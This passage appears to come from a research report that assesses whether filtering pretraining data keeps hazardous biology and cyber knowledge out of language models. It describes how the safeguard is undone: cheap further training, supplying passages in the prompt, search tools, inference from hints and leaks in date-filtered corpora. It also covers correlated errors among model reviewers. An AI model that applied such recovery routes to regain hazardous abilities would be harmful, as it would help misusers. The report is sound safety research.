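The protein researchers also estimated that reversing the safeguard of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100, based on a cost of about $50 for one of the original 10,000-step training runs. But the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one by the end of those runs, so the estimate covers only a partial recovery. Nobody has shown what a full recovery would cost. O'Brien and colleagues concede, however, that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra expense.

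It is less clear whether larger models are harder to restore, because the results of the protein and token-filtering studies seem to conflict. In the token-filtering study, larger models needed less further training as a share of the computing used to pretrain them. In the protein study, larger models needed more text as a share of their pretraining text. Part of the conflict may come from how much pretraining the models received. The largest medical model in the token-filtering study was trained on roughly 30 times as much text as the smallest, so the share needed for recovery could fall even if the amount rose. The protein models were all trained on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share and the amount had to rise together.

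The larger protein models needed more text to catch up, because filtering had left them further behind and this outweighed their faster learning. The researchers had guessed that larger models would need less, because they learn more from each example. A misuser has to pay for all the computing, so the total matters more to a safety case than the share. If the cost kept rising in proportion to model size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest protein model would cost between about $5,000 and $8,000. That estimate extrapolates a long way from five sizes of one kind of model, but a cost in that range would not stop a well-funded group.

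O'Brien and colleagues reply that the real obstacle is data. They point out that WMDP cost its makers more than $200,000, and they expect a collection of dangerous material to be harder to put together than one that experts built to be fairly harmless. On this view, a misuser who could afford the computing would still lack useful training data. But the $200,000 also paid for test questions and for parts of WMDP unrelated to biology. O'Brien and colleagues admit that no one knows how good a dataset has to be before training on it restores a dangerous ability.

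The reply of O'Brien and colleagues is weakest for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. The protein researchers therefore left the cost of finding data out of their estimate, and they caution that this may not be reasonable for other kinds of models. They describe filtering as "moderately effective" at making models worse at viral proteins, but not durable against someone who has the data and a modest budget. They suggest that developers and governments may also need to control access to the models or the data. If the reply is right, the safety of a filtered open-weight model depends partly on whether other people publish the missing material, which its developer cannot control.

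### Answering with the passage in hand

A filtered model can also get the missing knowledge from its prompt, without any further training. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of papers labelled hazardous. They gave their models each question twice, once alone and once with the summary that contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when given the summary.

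So the filter had kept facts out of the models, but the models could still use those facts when given them. They could still read, and they knew enough ordinary biology to understand a scientific summary. The test was easy, though, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer at once with the summary in hand. It shows that the models could find an answer on the page, but not that they could follow a long protocol or correct a mistake in one.

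Circuit breaking did better here, as models with this safeguard often failed to answer even when given the summary. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage. They also note that an attacker who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model would add little.

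Models might find supplied material harder to use when filtering has removed more of their knowledge of the subject. After token filtering, the medical models would repeat medical words from a question but almost always used them incorrectly. However, the experiments did not include supplied passages, and models that small are poor at reading comprehension anyway.

### Why filtering suits facts better than toxicity

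Results for toxic language have been less encouraging. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data, and both found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues compared two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one not. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt with further training, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

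O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the filter targets knowledge or a propensity. A filter can remove the few documents that state a scientific fact, but the words of an insult appear throughout ordinary text. A model that has learned to imitate many kinds of writing can also write rudely after seeing a few examples. Filtering might even do harm, because a model that has seen little toxic text may be worse at recognising it and therefore at avoiding it.

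This explanation is speculative, and the evidence for it comes from models that differ in size, training data and later training as well as in what the filter removed. The token-filtering paper offers some independent support. Its researchers trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering other questions normally. They expected a model would need to understand medicine to know which questions to refuse. But the model trained with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions.

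The researchers' explanation is that the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would not work for toxicity, because a model has already seen all the words in a toxic sentence and has to judge how the writer is using them. Removing whole documents did not have the same benefit. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, perhaps because the filter had left some medical words in the corpus, which made familiar and unfamiliar words harder to tell apart.

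The filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model could, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both subjects could probably teach a model to refuse questions about them, but would find it harder to teach it to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

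## Can a model work out, or be handed, what the filter removed?

A filtered model can score at chance on a test of hazardous facts and still become dangerous. It might infer a missing fact from harmless documents left in the corpus, which would make the reconstruction premise false. It might also receive the fact after pretraining, through further training or a search tool, which would make the persistence premise false.

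### Inferring what no document states

Suppose a developer deletes every document that states a certain fact but keeps hundreds that hint at it. If a model puts the hints together during training, and can later use the fact without having the hints in its prompt (its "context"), it has done what researchers call out-of-context reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this ability. The concern was that a developer could remove all explicit statements of a dangerous fact and still leave implicit evidence, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

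In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a known city and one of five places with code names such as "City 50337". Each code name stood for a major city, such as Paris or Tokyo. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. Identifying a place required combining statements. The researchers asked which city each code name stood for, with none of the statements in the prompt and no chance to reason step by step. The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time.

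Other tasks gave mixed results. Models trained on individual input-output pairs from an unnamed function could often write out its definition if it was simple. Models trained on individual coin flips picked up the difference between a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time, a difference that takes at least 122 flips to detect with 90% confidence. But their absolute accuracy on coins was low, and models did poorly when the data came from a mixture of two functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

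Deleting every statement of a fact does not guarantee that a model won't learn it. Reconstructing a laboratory procedure would be much harder, though. The experiment used about 5,000 statements about each code name, whereas hints in a real corpus are scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. GPT-3.5 also knew about Paris already and only had to attach a new name to it, while a filtered model would have to work out something it had never read about. The researchers thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety.

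*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) came closer to testing a model that truly lacks a piece of knowledge, by asking whether a model could discover the number zero. Models about the size of GPT-2 could not do it unaided, whether or not they had first learned ordinary language. They improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples of zero, and the models that had learned language needed about half as many. The premise that a model cannot reconstruct missing knowledge therefore held for small models without examples, but a relatively small number of examples undermined it. If hazardous knowledge behaves like arithmetic in this respect, the examples a filter misses matter more than what a model can infer without any.

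### Models that have read nothing after a certain year

Some researchers train language models only on text from before a chosen date, often so that a model used to study forecasting cannot have read the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models of this kind, also describes ChronoGPT, a series with a cut-off for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, whose cut-offs run from 1913 to 1946. These models are a good test of whether a developer can know that something was not in the data, because a date is a much simpler rule for exclusion than a definition of hazardous biology, and anyone can check the result by asking the model about famous events after that date.

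In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic wording. The model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. A well-informed reader in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, then governor of New York, but not the names of the laws. The model could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

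Later knowledge can enter such a corpus through misdated documents or additions to old ones. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with an updated preface from a 1960 edition. Levine and colleagues also found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages were more accurate than older software but tended to insert modern facts into the text.

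*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens with an intended cutoff of 1913, nearly 98% of them from Harvard Library's digitised books. The model still knew about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The developers traced both leaks to their source. They had filtered by the main date in each library record, which for a journal can be the year it began, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes published decades later. The inventory premise failed here even though every source had a record, because the developers misunderstood what one field in the records meant.

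Luo and colleagues also measured how much had leaked into several of these models, using 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. Under strict marking, an answer had to give the correct year and some information not in the question. One version of their model recalled 6.2% of the events before its cut-off and 0.1% (one of 1,168) of those after it.

The corpus may be less clean than that result suggests, because a model that recalls only one in sixteen of the events it was meant to learn would miss most of the leaked ones too. If it recalled both at the same rate, one success would imply that about sixteen later events were in the corpus. The true number could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents, but an estimate based on a single success is very rough.

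The results for talkie show the same problem more directly. Under strict marking it recalled 34.5% of the earlier events and none of the 1,025 later ones, although its developers had already found that it had learned about Roosevelt's presidency. According to The Decoder, it also answered that a second world war was unlikely, despite having learned some details of that war. A model can learn a leaked fact and not use it to answer a particular question, and a misuser can ask in many more ways than a tester did. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the fact was never in the corpus.

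These models showed little sign of working out the future on their own. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. The researchers also gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models wrote some correct programs and improved slowly with size, but every correct program was a single line or a small change to an example. One model turned an encoding function into a decoding function by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

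Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", which is hard to reconcile with the leaks they report. If a later and larger model of this kind wrote a sophisticated program, its developers would first have to rule out that it had read a misdated computing manual.

### What stronger reasoning can recover

Inference is just as hard to tell from memory in models trained on modern text. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model pairs of explanations from five episodes, three from the history of science and two invented, and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity did with Lorentz's equations. The model was right 87% of the time when the episodes had their real names and 48% when the researchers disguised them, about the same as guessing. It still recognised relativity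 every time, probably because the formula revealed the answer. The test covered only one model, with 60 trials per condition, but it suggests that some apparent discoveries are recall. A filtered model that produces a removed fact may therefore be recalling it from a document the filter missed.

Newer models seem better at drawing conclusions from the same evidence. In *Unsatz* (2026), nine language models acting as agents had to discover the laws of 80 artificial worlds by paying for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the other seven solved between 17 and 24. To see whether the failures came from poor data or poor reasoning, the researchers fitted programs with the correct structure to the data the agents had bought. In 268 of the 490 failed attempts, the fitted program passed the hidden tests, so the agent had already bought enough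 data.

If this carries over to real science, better reasoning makes some withheld facts easier to derive, because a model can get more out of the same indirect evidence in a filtered corpus. A safety case that relies on the reconstruction premise would then need new support for each more capable model, even if the corpus and the filter stayed the same. The finding that filtering reduced medical ability proportionally more in larger models is only partly reassuring, because those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and could not reason at length.

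But reasoning can only recover facts that follow from other facts. A model can derive the inverse of a function, or notice that two papers together imply a third result. It cannot deduce which mutations arose when a particular laboratory passed a virus between animals, because others could have arisen and only the experiment shows which did. The agents in *Unsatz* could run experiments whenever they had the budget, while a model answering questions about a pathogen has no laboratory. A model can also predict some facts that it cannot deduce, though without certainty. For example, the protein study found that training on measurements of non-viral proteins made filtered models better at predicting the effects of viral mutations.

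*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theory of this middle ground. It places discovery in a narrow "frontier" of claims that the training data make more plausible than noise but do not settle. In this frontier, a model will produce false claims along with true ones, and the theory bounds the ratio between them. An expert with a laboratory can test the model's suggestions, but someone without one can't easily tell which are true, so the reconstruction premise protects better against novices than against well-equipped groups.

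People learn much of the practical know-how behind laboratory procedures by doing them, such as how a healthy culture looks or how hard to shake a flask, and they seldom write it down. If this know-how was never in the corpus, filtering is not the reason a model lacks it. Filtering can remove the troubleshooting notes and detailed protocols that people do write, and these may help a novice more than the bare facts would.

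### The weights and the system around them

Even if a model cannot reconstruct what the filter removed, its developer can show only that the weights lack the knowledge. The product people use may also give the model a search tool, documents that users upload, and stored notes from earlier conversations. A safety case for the product has to cover all of these, and later training may change the weights.

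*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) counts a model as exposed to a text if the text was in either the pretraining data or the instruction-tuning data, the example conversations that teach a model to follow requests. Even perfect filtering of the pretraining data therefore does not prevent exposure to a text that comes back in an example conversation.

Luo and colleagues set an unusually strict rule to meet this condition. Each example answer could use only words from its pre-1913 source, plus common grammatical words such as "the", and a program discarded any answer that broke the rule. A company filtering out dangerous biology could not restrict a commercial assistant's vocabulary this way, so it would need a classifier for its later training data too, and that classifier would also miss some dangerous material.

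Search tools are a harder problem because they put new passages in the prompt, and the supplied-passage test showed that filtered models can use those. A developer who hosts the model can restrict what its search tool returns, but relying on those restrictions is a control argument, and the developer has to show that they work. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool.

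### Could a person find it anyway?

Defenders of filtering can extend a point O'Brien and colleagues made about supplied passages, and reply that a person with the same search tool could find and read the material without the model. If so, the system gives its user little that a search engine doesn't, and the knowledge missing from the weights still matters because the model cannot fill the gaps between the documents it finds.

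The reply is strongest when one document contains everything a person needs in terms a non-expert can understand, and weaker when the work lies in finding, combining and interpreting many documents. A capable agent can read hundreds of papers, translate foreign ones and explain their jargon to a novice. Search can also make reconstruction possible again, since an agent can gather scattered hints into one prompt and reason about them step by step. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 mostly failed to infer the hidden facts from examples in its prompt, but it was not allowed to reason step by step. GPT-4 did better in preliminary experiments.

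A filtered model might still be a poor research assistant, because it may not know which terms to search for or recognise a mistake in what it finds. The token-filtered models' misuse of medical words is some evidence of this, but a large model with a good grasp of general biology could look up the words it did not know.

Researchers could test the reply by giving three groups of novices the same harmless laboratory-planning task. One group would have only a search engine, the second would have a search engine connected to a filtered model, and the third would have a search engine connected to an unfiltered model. If the first two groups performed equally well, the reply would hold for that task. If the filtered model helped as much as the unfiltered one, filtering would have added little protection to a system with search. The supplied-passage experiment cannot settle this because it compared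 models with one another and gave them the passage instead of making them find it.

The reply also changes what the developer has to prove, from the claim that the system cannot provide harmful help to the claim that the help makes little difference because people can get it elsewhere. The second claim depends on how good search engines are, how skilled the misuser is and what other people publish, and the training data cannot establish any of these.

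An argument from training data therefore works best for knowledge that comes from experiments, appears in few documents and is hard to find online. Unpublished or closely held details of how to produce or modify a pathogen could qualify, as long as no one puts them into later training data or a prompt. If the model cannot search, the argument can also cover rare facts that are public but hard for a novice to find.

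The argument from filtered training data is much weaker for textbook chemistry and biology, which many documents repeat and any search engine can supply. It is weaker still for cyberattacks, because a model that is good at programming can look for flaws in whatever code the user gives it. Removing descriptions of known vulnerabilities would not remove that skill, and removing all the code that teaches it would leave a model that could not program.

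## Which developers have relied on filtering, and what have they published?

Several developers have said publicly that they filter training data for safety, but few have said exactly what they removed or how well the filter worked. The fullest account is of an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who published their filtering code, training data and models, and the share of documents they removed. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. A company training a large model could easily afford that. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues also observed that some providers of language models reported filtering their data for safety but none described their methods. This is still largely true of language models, although the makers of biology models have been more precise.

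### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. In the model card (a document in which a developer describes a model's training, tests and limits), the company wrote that it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the passage.

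The passage gives a subject and a stage of training, but not what counted as hazardous, how much text the filters removed or how much they missed. Reusing a filter saves work, but a filter that performed well on GPT-4o's corpus might do worse on a corpus drawn from other sources. Anything hazardous that the original definition left out would also be missed when filtering the new model's data.

In addition to filtering, OpenAI's researchers estimated the worst case by training gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They reported that the resulting models still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released. This argument is based on tests of the finished model, so it would work even if the filter had done nothing. Its main assumption is that attackers will not train the model better than OpenAI did, including with methods invented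 after the release.

### Biology models that leave out viruses

Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences from the Arc Institute, and ESM3-open, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, are both open-weight. Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. They reported that this made the model perform poorly on those viruses. ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. This made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

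These developers could say exactly what they excluded because public databases record which organism a sequence came from. The rule "no viruses that infect eukaryotes" is simple, and an outsider with the training data could check whether the developers had followed it. But it removes many harmless viruses along with the dangerous ones, and it does not cover bacteria or the toxins they make.

Outside researchers have also tested filtering. Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on the excluded viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so no one can tell how much of the lost ability they recovered. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a collaboration between Scale AI, Princeton, SecureBio and others that also examined whether further training can undo filtering.

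### Meta, Google and Anthropic

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model. Meta credits pretraining data filtering, safety training and guardrails around the model for Muse Spark's strong refusals of requests about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. This claim is weaker than an inability argument, because a model can refuse a question that it could answer well.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged that Muse Spark was likely to be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The model scored 88.4% on the biology part of WMDP, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta also used 16 tasks that experts thought likely to hold up someone making a biological weapon. A version of Muse Spark trained to be helpful without the usual refusals earned at least half the available points on 8 of them.

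Developers filter pretraining data before training a model, so the model that Meta rated "high risk" was presumably trained on filtered data. The filter did not remove enough dangerous knowledge to make the model safe. Meta may have targeted a narrow set of extremely dangerous material that WMDP does not cover, but its report does not describe the filter. The section on chemical and biological safeguards covers refusals, resistance to attempts to trick the model, and monitoring of users, and Meta says there that it is not listing every safeguard.

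Filtering might still have helped with refusals, as it did in the token-filtering experiments. But the models in those experiments only had to detect unfamiliar words, and a model that scores 88% on WMDP must have learned most of the vocabulary.

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists the safeguards Meta applied during training, and data filtering is not among them. The model scored 86.5% on WMDP's biology questions. Meta argued that releasing it was unlikely to enable new threats because its abilities were in line with other models its size and below larger open-weight models. Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, and a model trained this way can learn hazardous facts from its teacher even if its other training data contain none.

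Meta followed it in October with a much larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), the company said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model had met its release criteria.

Developers can mean quite different things by "filtered". The protein study lists Google's Gemma models among those whose developers filter pretraining data, but the filters described in Gemma 3's model card target child sexual abuse material, personal information, and content that is unsafe or of low quality under Google's policies. A developer can apply all of these and leave most virology papers in the corpus. The later Gemma 4 31B scored 85.9% on WMDP's biology questions when Meta tested it alongside Glimmer.

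In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to identify harmful CBRN text and trained models from scratch without it. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing by a third, and it preserved the model's useful abilities. The remaining two-thirds would be too much for an inability argument, and Chen and colleagues presented the work as an experiment, not as a reason to release a particular model. For Claude Opus 4, released the same year, Anthropic adopted stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons.

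### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest recent case of a developer citing filtering for an open-weight release. The Chinese company introduced the model on 24 October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and its reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills.

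The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found security material and vulnerability-research tasks in its midtraining corpus and reinforcement-learning environments, and removed them from both. If Moonshot did not also filter the much larger pretraining corpus, the model could still have been trained on a great deal of public writing about software vulnerabilities.

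Moonshot supported its claim by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version that lacked the risk-reduction measures. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version scored 90.5%. The comparison is useful because it isolates the effect of the measures, which neither OpenAI nor Meta did for its filter. Although the filtered model failed about twice as often, the effect was small, because it still succeeded about four times in five. If its failures were independent, an attacker who tried each task twice would succeed about 96% of the time.

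According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), Moonshot acknowledged that K3.1 Pro keeps some ability to find security flaws but said that other advanced models are better at it. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. Its claim is therefore about how K3.1 Pro compares with other models, and it would be false if the model were stronger than Moonshot's test indicated.

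No one outside the company had verified the results when Moonshot announced them. Government testers had examined the previous model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that a UK test found K3 far behind the leading models in cyber capabilities. That finding can't be applied to K3.1 Pro, which outperformed K3 on Moonshot's test even after filtering.

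### How the accounts compare

| Model | Material removed | Method | Evidence offered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental models of O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological weapons: 8.42% of pretraining documents and up to 9.36% of later ones | Blocklist, plus a classifier in some versions | Comparison with an unfiltered model | Anyone can inspect the code, data and models |
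| gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity; share not given | Filters reused from GPT-4o | Tests after further training by OpenAI | None known for the filter |
| Evo 2 | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Exclusion by type of organism | Poor performance on those viruses | Further training on the excluded genomes |
| ESM3-open | A large set of viral proteins | Exclusion of viral sequences | Worse predictions for viral proteins, little change for others | Tests of the same approach on other protein models |
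| Muse Spark | Not specified | Not specified | Refusal rates | None known for the filter |
| Anthropic's experimental models | CBRN text | Classifier | Margin over random guessing fell by a third | None known |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber data and tasks; share not reported | Not reported | Comparison with a version without the measures | None at announcement |

Moonshot has disclosed more than OpenAI or Meta by comparing scores and identifying the stages it filtered. But outsiders can conclude from the comparison only that the measures had some effect. Without knowing how Moonshot defined the material to filter, what share of the data it removed and roughly how much the filter missed, they can't tell whether a better filter would have made a bigger difference or whether the model learned to hack mainly from ordinary code.

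Developers have commercial reasons for withholding details, whether or not disclosure would be dangerous. A researcher told Fortune that companies reveal little about pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. A full account of a filter would reveal something about the sources it was applied to.

A developer could also give a safety reason for withholding details of its filter. A list of everything the filter targets would show what specialists consider most dangerous, and examples of what it missed could point directly to hazardous documents. This is a good argument for keeping some blocklists and removed documents private. It is weak for protein databases, where the excluded viral sequences are already public. It also doesn't apply to summary figures, such as the share of documents removed or an estimate of recall from a hand-labelled sample, because these would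 not tell a misuser where to look.

Researchers have already published methods without publishing the most sensitive material. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, while the WMDP team makes the papers behind the blocklist available only to registered users. SecureBio provides its BioTIER test prompts on request. A company could publish its summary figures and show the rest to an auditor in confidence.

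### Is filtering a reason to release a model's weights?

Moonshot makes the most direct case for relying on filtering. Filtering reduces a dangerous ability before release, and the developer cannot add monitoring to the copies afterwards. Moonshot also argues that open-weight models improve security because they help more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems. If filtering removed most of the offensive skill and kept the defensive skill, a release could make attacks easier to prevent. But finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and Moonshot's test measured finding and exploiting flaws together, so it can't show how the filter affected each.

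The case also depends on comparisons with other models, as Meta's did for Muse Glimmer. This is reasonable when an equally capable model is already available to everyone, since withholding another one would achieve little. But if every developer uses the strongest existing open model as its standard, one careless release raises the limit for all of them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* points out that developers alone decide whether to release a model, and that they have no shared standards for doing so.

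Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, warned in the autumn of 2026 that filtering alone does not make open-weight models safe. Attackers can train the model on relevant material or put that material in the prompt, and he worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He also thought his paper was too optimistic because it focused on what filtering could achieve and should have tried harder to defeat it.

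O'Brien has also changed his mind about the argument that a model with a search tool adds little to what a person could do with the same tool. He knows how to program, but AI agents still help him a great deal by running his experiments around the clock, and the argument leaves out that labour.

O'Brien's warning against treating filtering as sufficient applies more clearly to how developers' claims reach the public than to the developers themselves. OpenAI also tested further training, Meta relied on several safeguards, and Moonshot admitted that some ability remained. But someone who reads a headline saying that a company has curbed a model's hacking ability would have little idea that the model still scored 81%. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that would stop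 a model from learning a dangerous subject later or reasoning about it from a prompt, which he regards as an unsolved scientific problem.

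## What changes when AI systems decide which documents are hazardous?

The filters described so far already depend on language models, because people cannot read every document. Spending one minute on each of the 410 million pretraining documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered would take a person about 3,400 years of full-time work. People choose the subject and check some of the results, while models make most of the decisions in between. This is a problem for the removal premise, because models often also judge how much a filter missed.

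### What models already decide

O'Brien and colleagues began with papers that people had sorted. Llama models then drafted the blocklist, rewrote papers in other styles and labelled about 75,000 web pages, which the researchers used to train and test their classifier. Only about a third of the 30,330 test documents came directly from WMDP's creators.

For web pages, the test treated Llama's judgments as correct. The blocklist's measured precision fell when the researchers added these pages to the test, but that drop reflects only how often Llama rejected pages flagged by a blocklist of Llama's own terms. A specialist might have rejected more or fewer of them.

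People still made several important choices. The researchers adjusted Llama's instructions until it scored well on a separate set of labelled documents. They kept a blocklist term only if at least 40% of its appearances in the sorted papers were in hazardous ones, a rule that depends on human labels.

In the experiments on withholding medicine, one model had even more roles. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Claude Sonnet 4 decided which of the autoencoder's features concerned medicine, labelled web pages, removed stray documents from the test texts, graded the trained models' written answers and counted their refusals. If it did not regard nutrition as part of medicine, the filter might leave nutrition in the corpus and the test texts might omit it, so the models' scores would not reveal the gap. The researchers had some protection against this because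 they also used medical exams that Claude had not written.

### Anthropic's six classifiers

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding CBRN text. The one that needed the least compute searched each document for names on a list of dangerous items. Another counted pairs of neighbouring words. A third used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and a fourth gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content and asked it to flag text that met it. A fifth compared how well a model specialised in harmful text and an ordinary model predicted each document. If the specialised model did much better, the document was probably harmful.

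The researchers had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model produced the harmless examples by answering ordinary biology and chemistry questions, and a version of it without the usual refusals produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The researchers scored all the classifiers except the name search, which was meant to catch only some kinds of harm. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier had the highest F1, a score out of 1 that combines precision and recall, at 0.96. The small fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

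Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best test score but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the small classifier scanned everything. Adding Claude as a second stage did not help. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on CBRN questions than one trained without any filtering. Adding the name search did not consistently help either, so the researchers used the small classifier alone.

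Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differed from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. The test was probably too easy as well. A direct answer to an exam question covers one topic, while a web page may contain a useful passage within a long discussion of something else. The winning classifier also used the same model that wrote the test examples, which may have made them unusually easy for it to sort.

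People checked the filter's precision by looking at samples of the real documents it flagged, and found that they contained the kind of material the researchers wanted to remove. Checking its recall would require looking for hazardous text among the documents it did not flag.

The cut of a third that Chen and colleagues reported is a share of the model's lead over guessing, which would score 25%. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%:

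(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The score fell by only about 9% of its original value. The 33% figure is also imprecise, since each score had a margin of error of 0.4 points. If the two errors went in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise score 80%.

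Synthetic tests posed a similar problem for a classifier that Anthropic developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which monitors conversations for signs of nuclear weapons development and does not filter training data. The company generated hundreds of test prompts, and the agency confirmed that the classifier's labels matched the expected ones. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary use.

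In real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. It also caught test attacks by Anthropic staff who did not know it was running, so the synthetic test had some value. But the test did not include enough of the ambiguous cases that occur in practice, even though government specialists had checked its labels.

### When two reviewers miss the same documents

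A developer who does not trust one model could ask a second to check its work. Suppose each misses 10% of hazardous documents. If their misses are independent, only 1% of hazardous documents get past both, but if they miss nearly all the same documents, close to 10% do, and the second model adds almost nothing. In general, if each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

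Recent studies have found substantial correlations between the errors of different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

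The same pattern appears when models judge other models' work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between models from Google's Gemini family. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and no weighting fixed this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge tended to be wrong on the same cases, so chaining them gained little.

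The correlation was even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 for three models from different companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

None of these studies measured how well models label hazardous documents, so the figures can only illustrate the size of the problem. The table applies them to two reviewers that each have a true recall of 90% and never flag harmless text. The last column shows what a developer would conclude about the first reviewer by treating the second's labels as correct.

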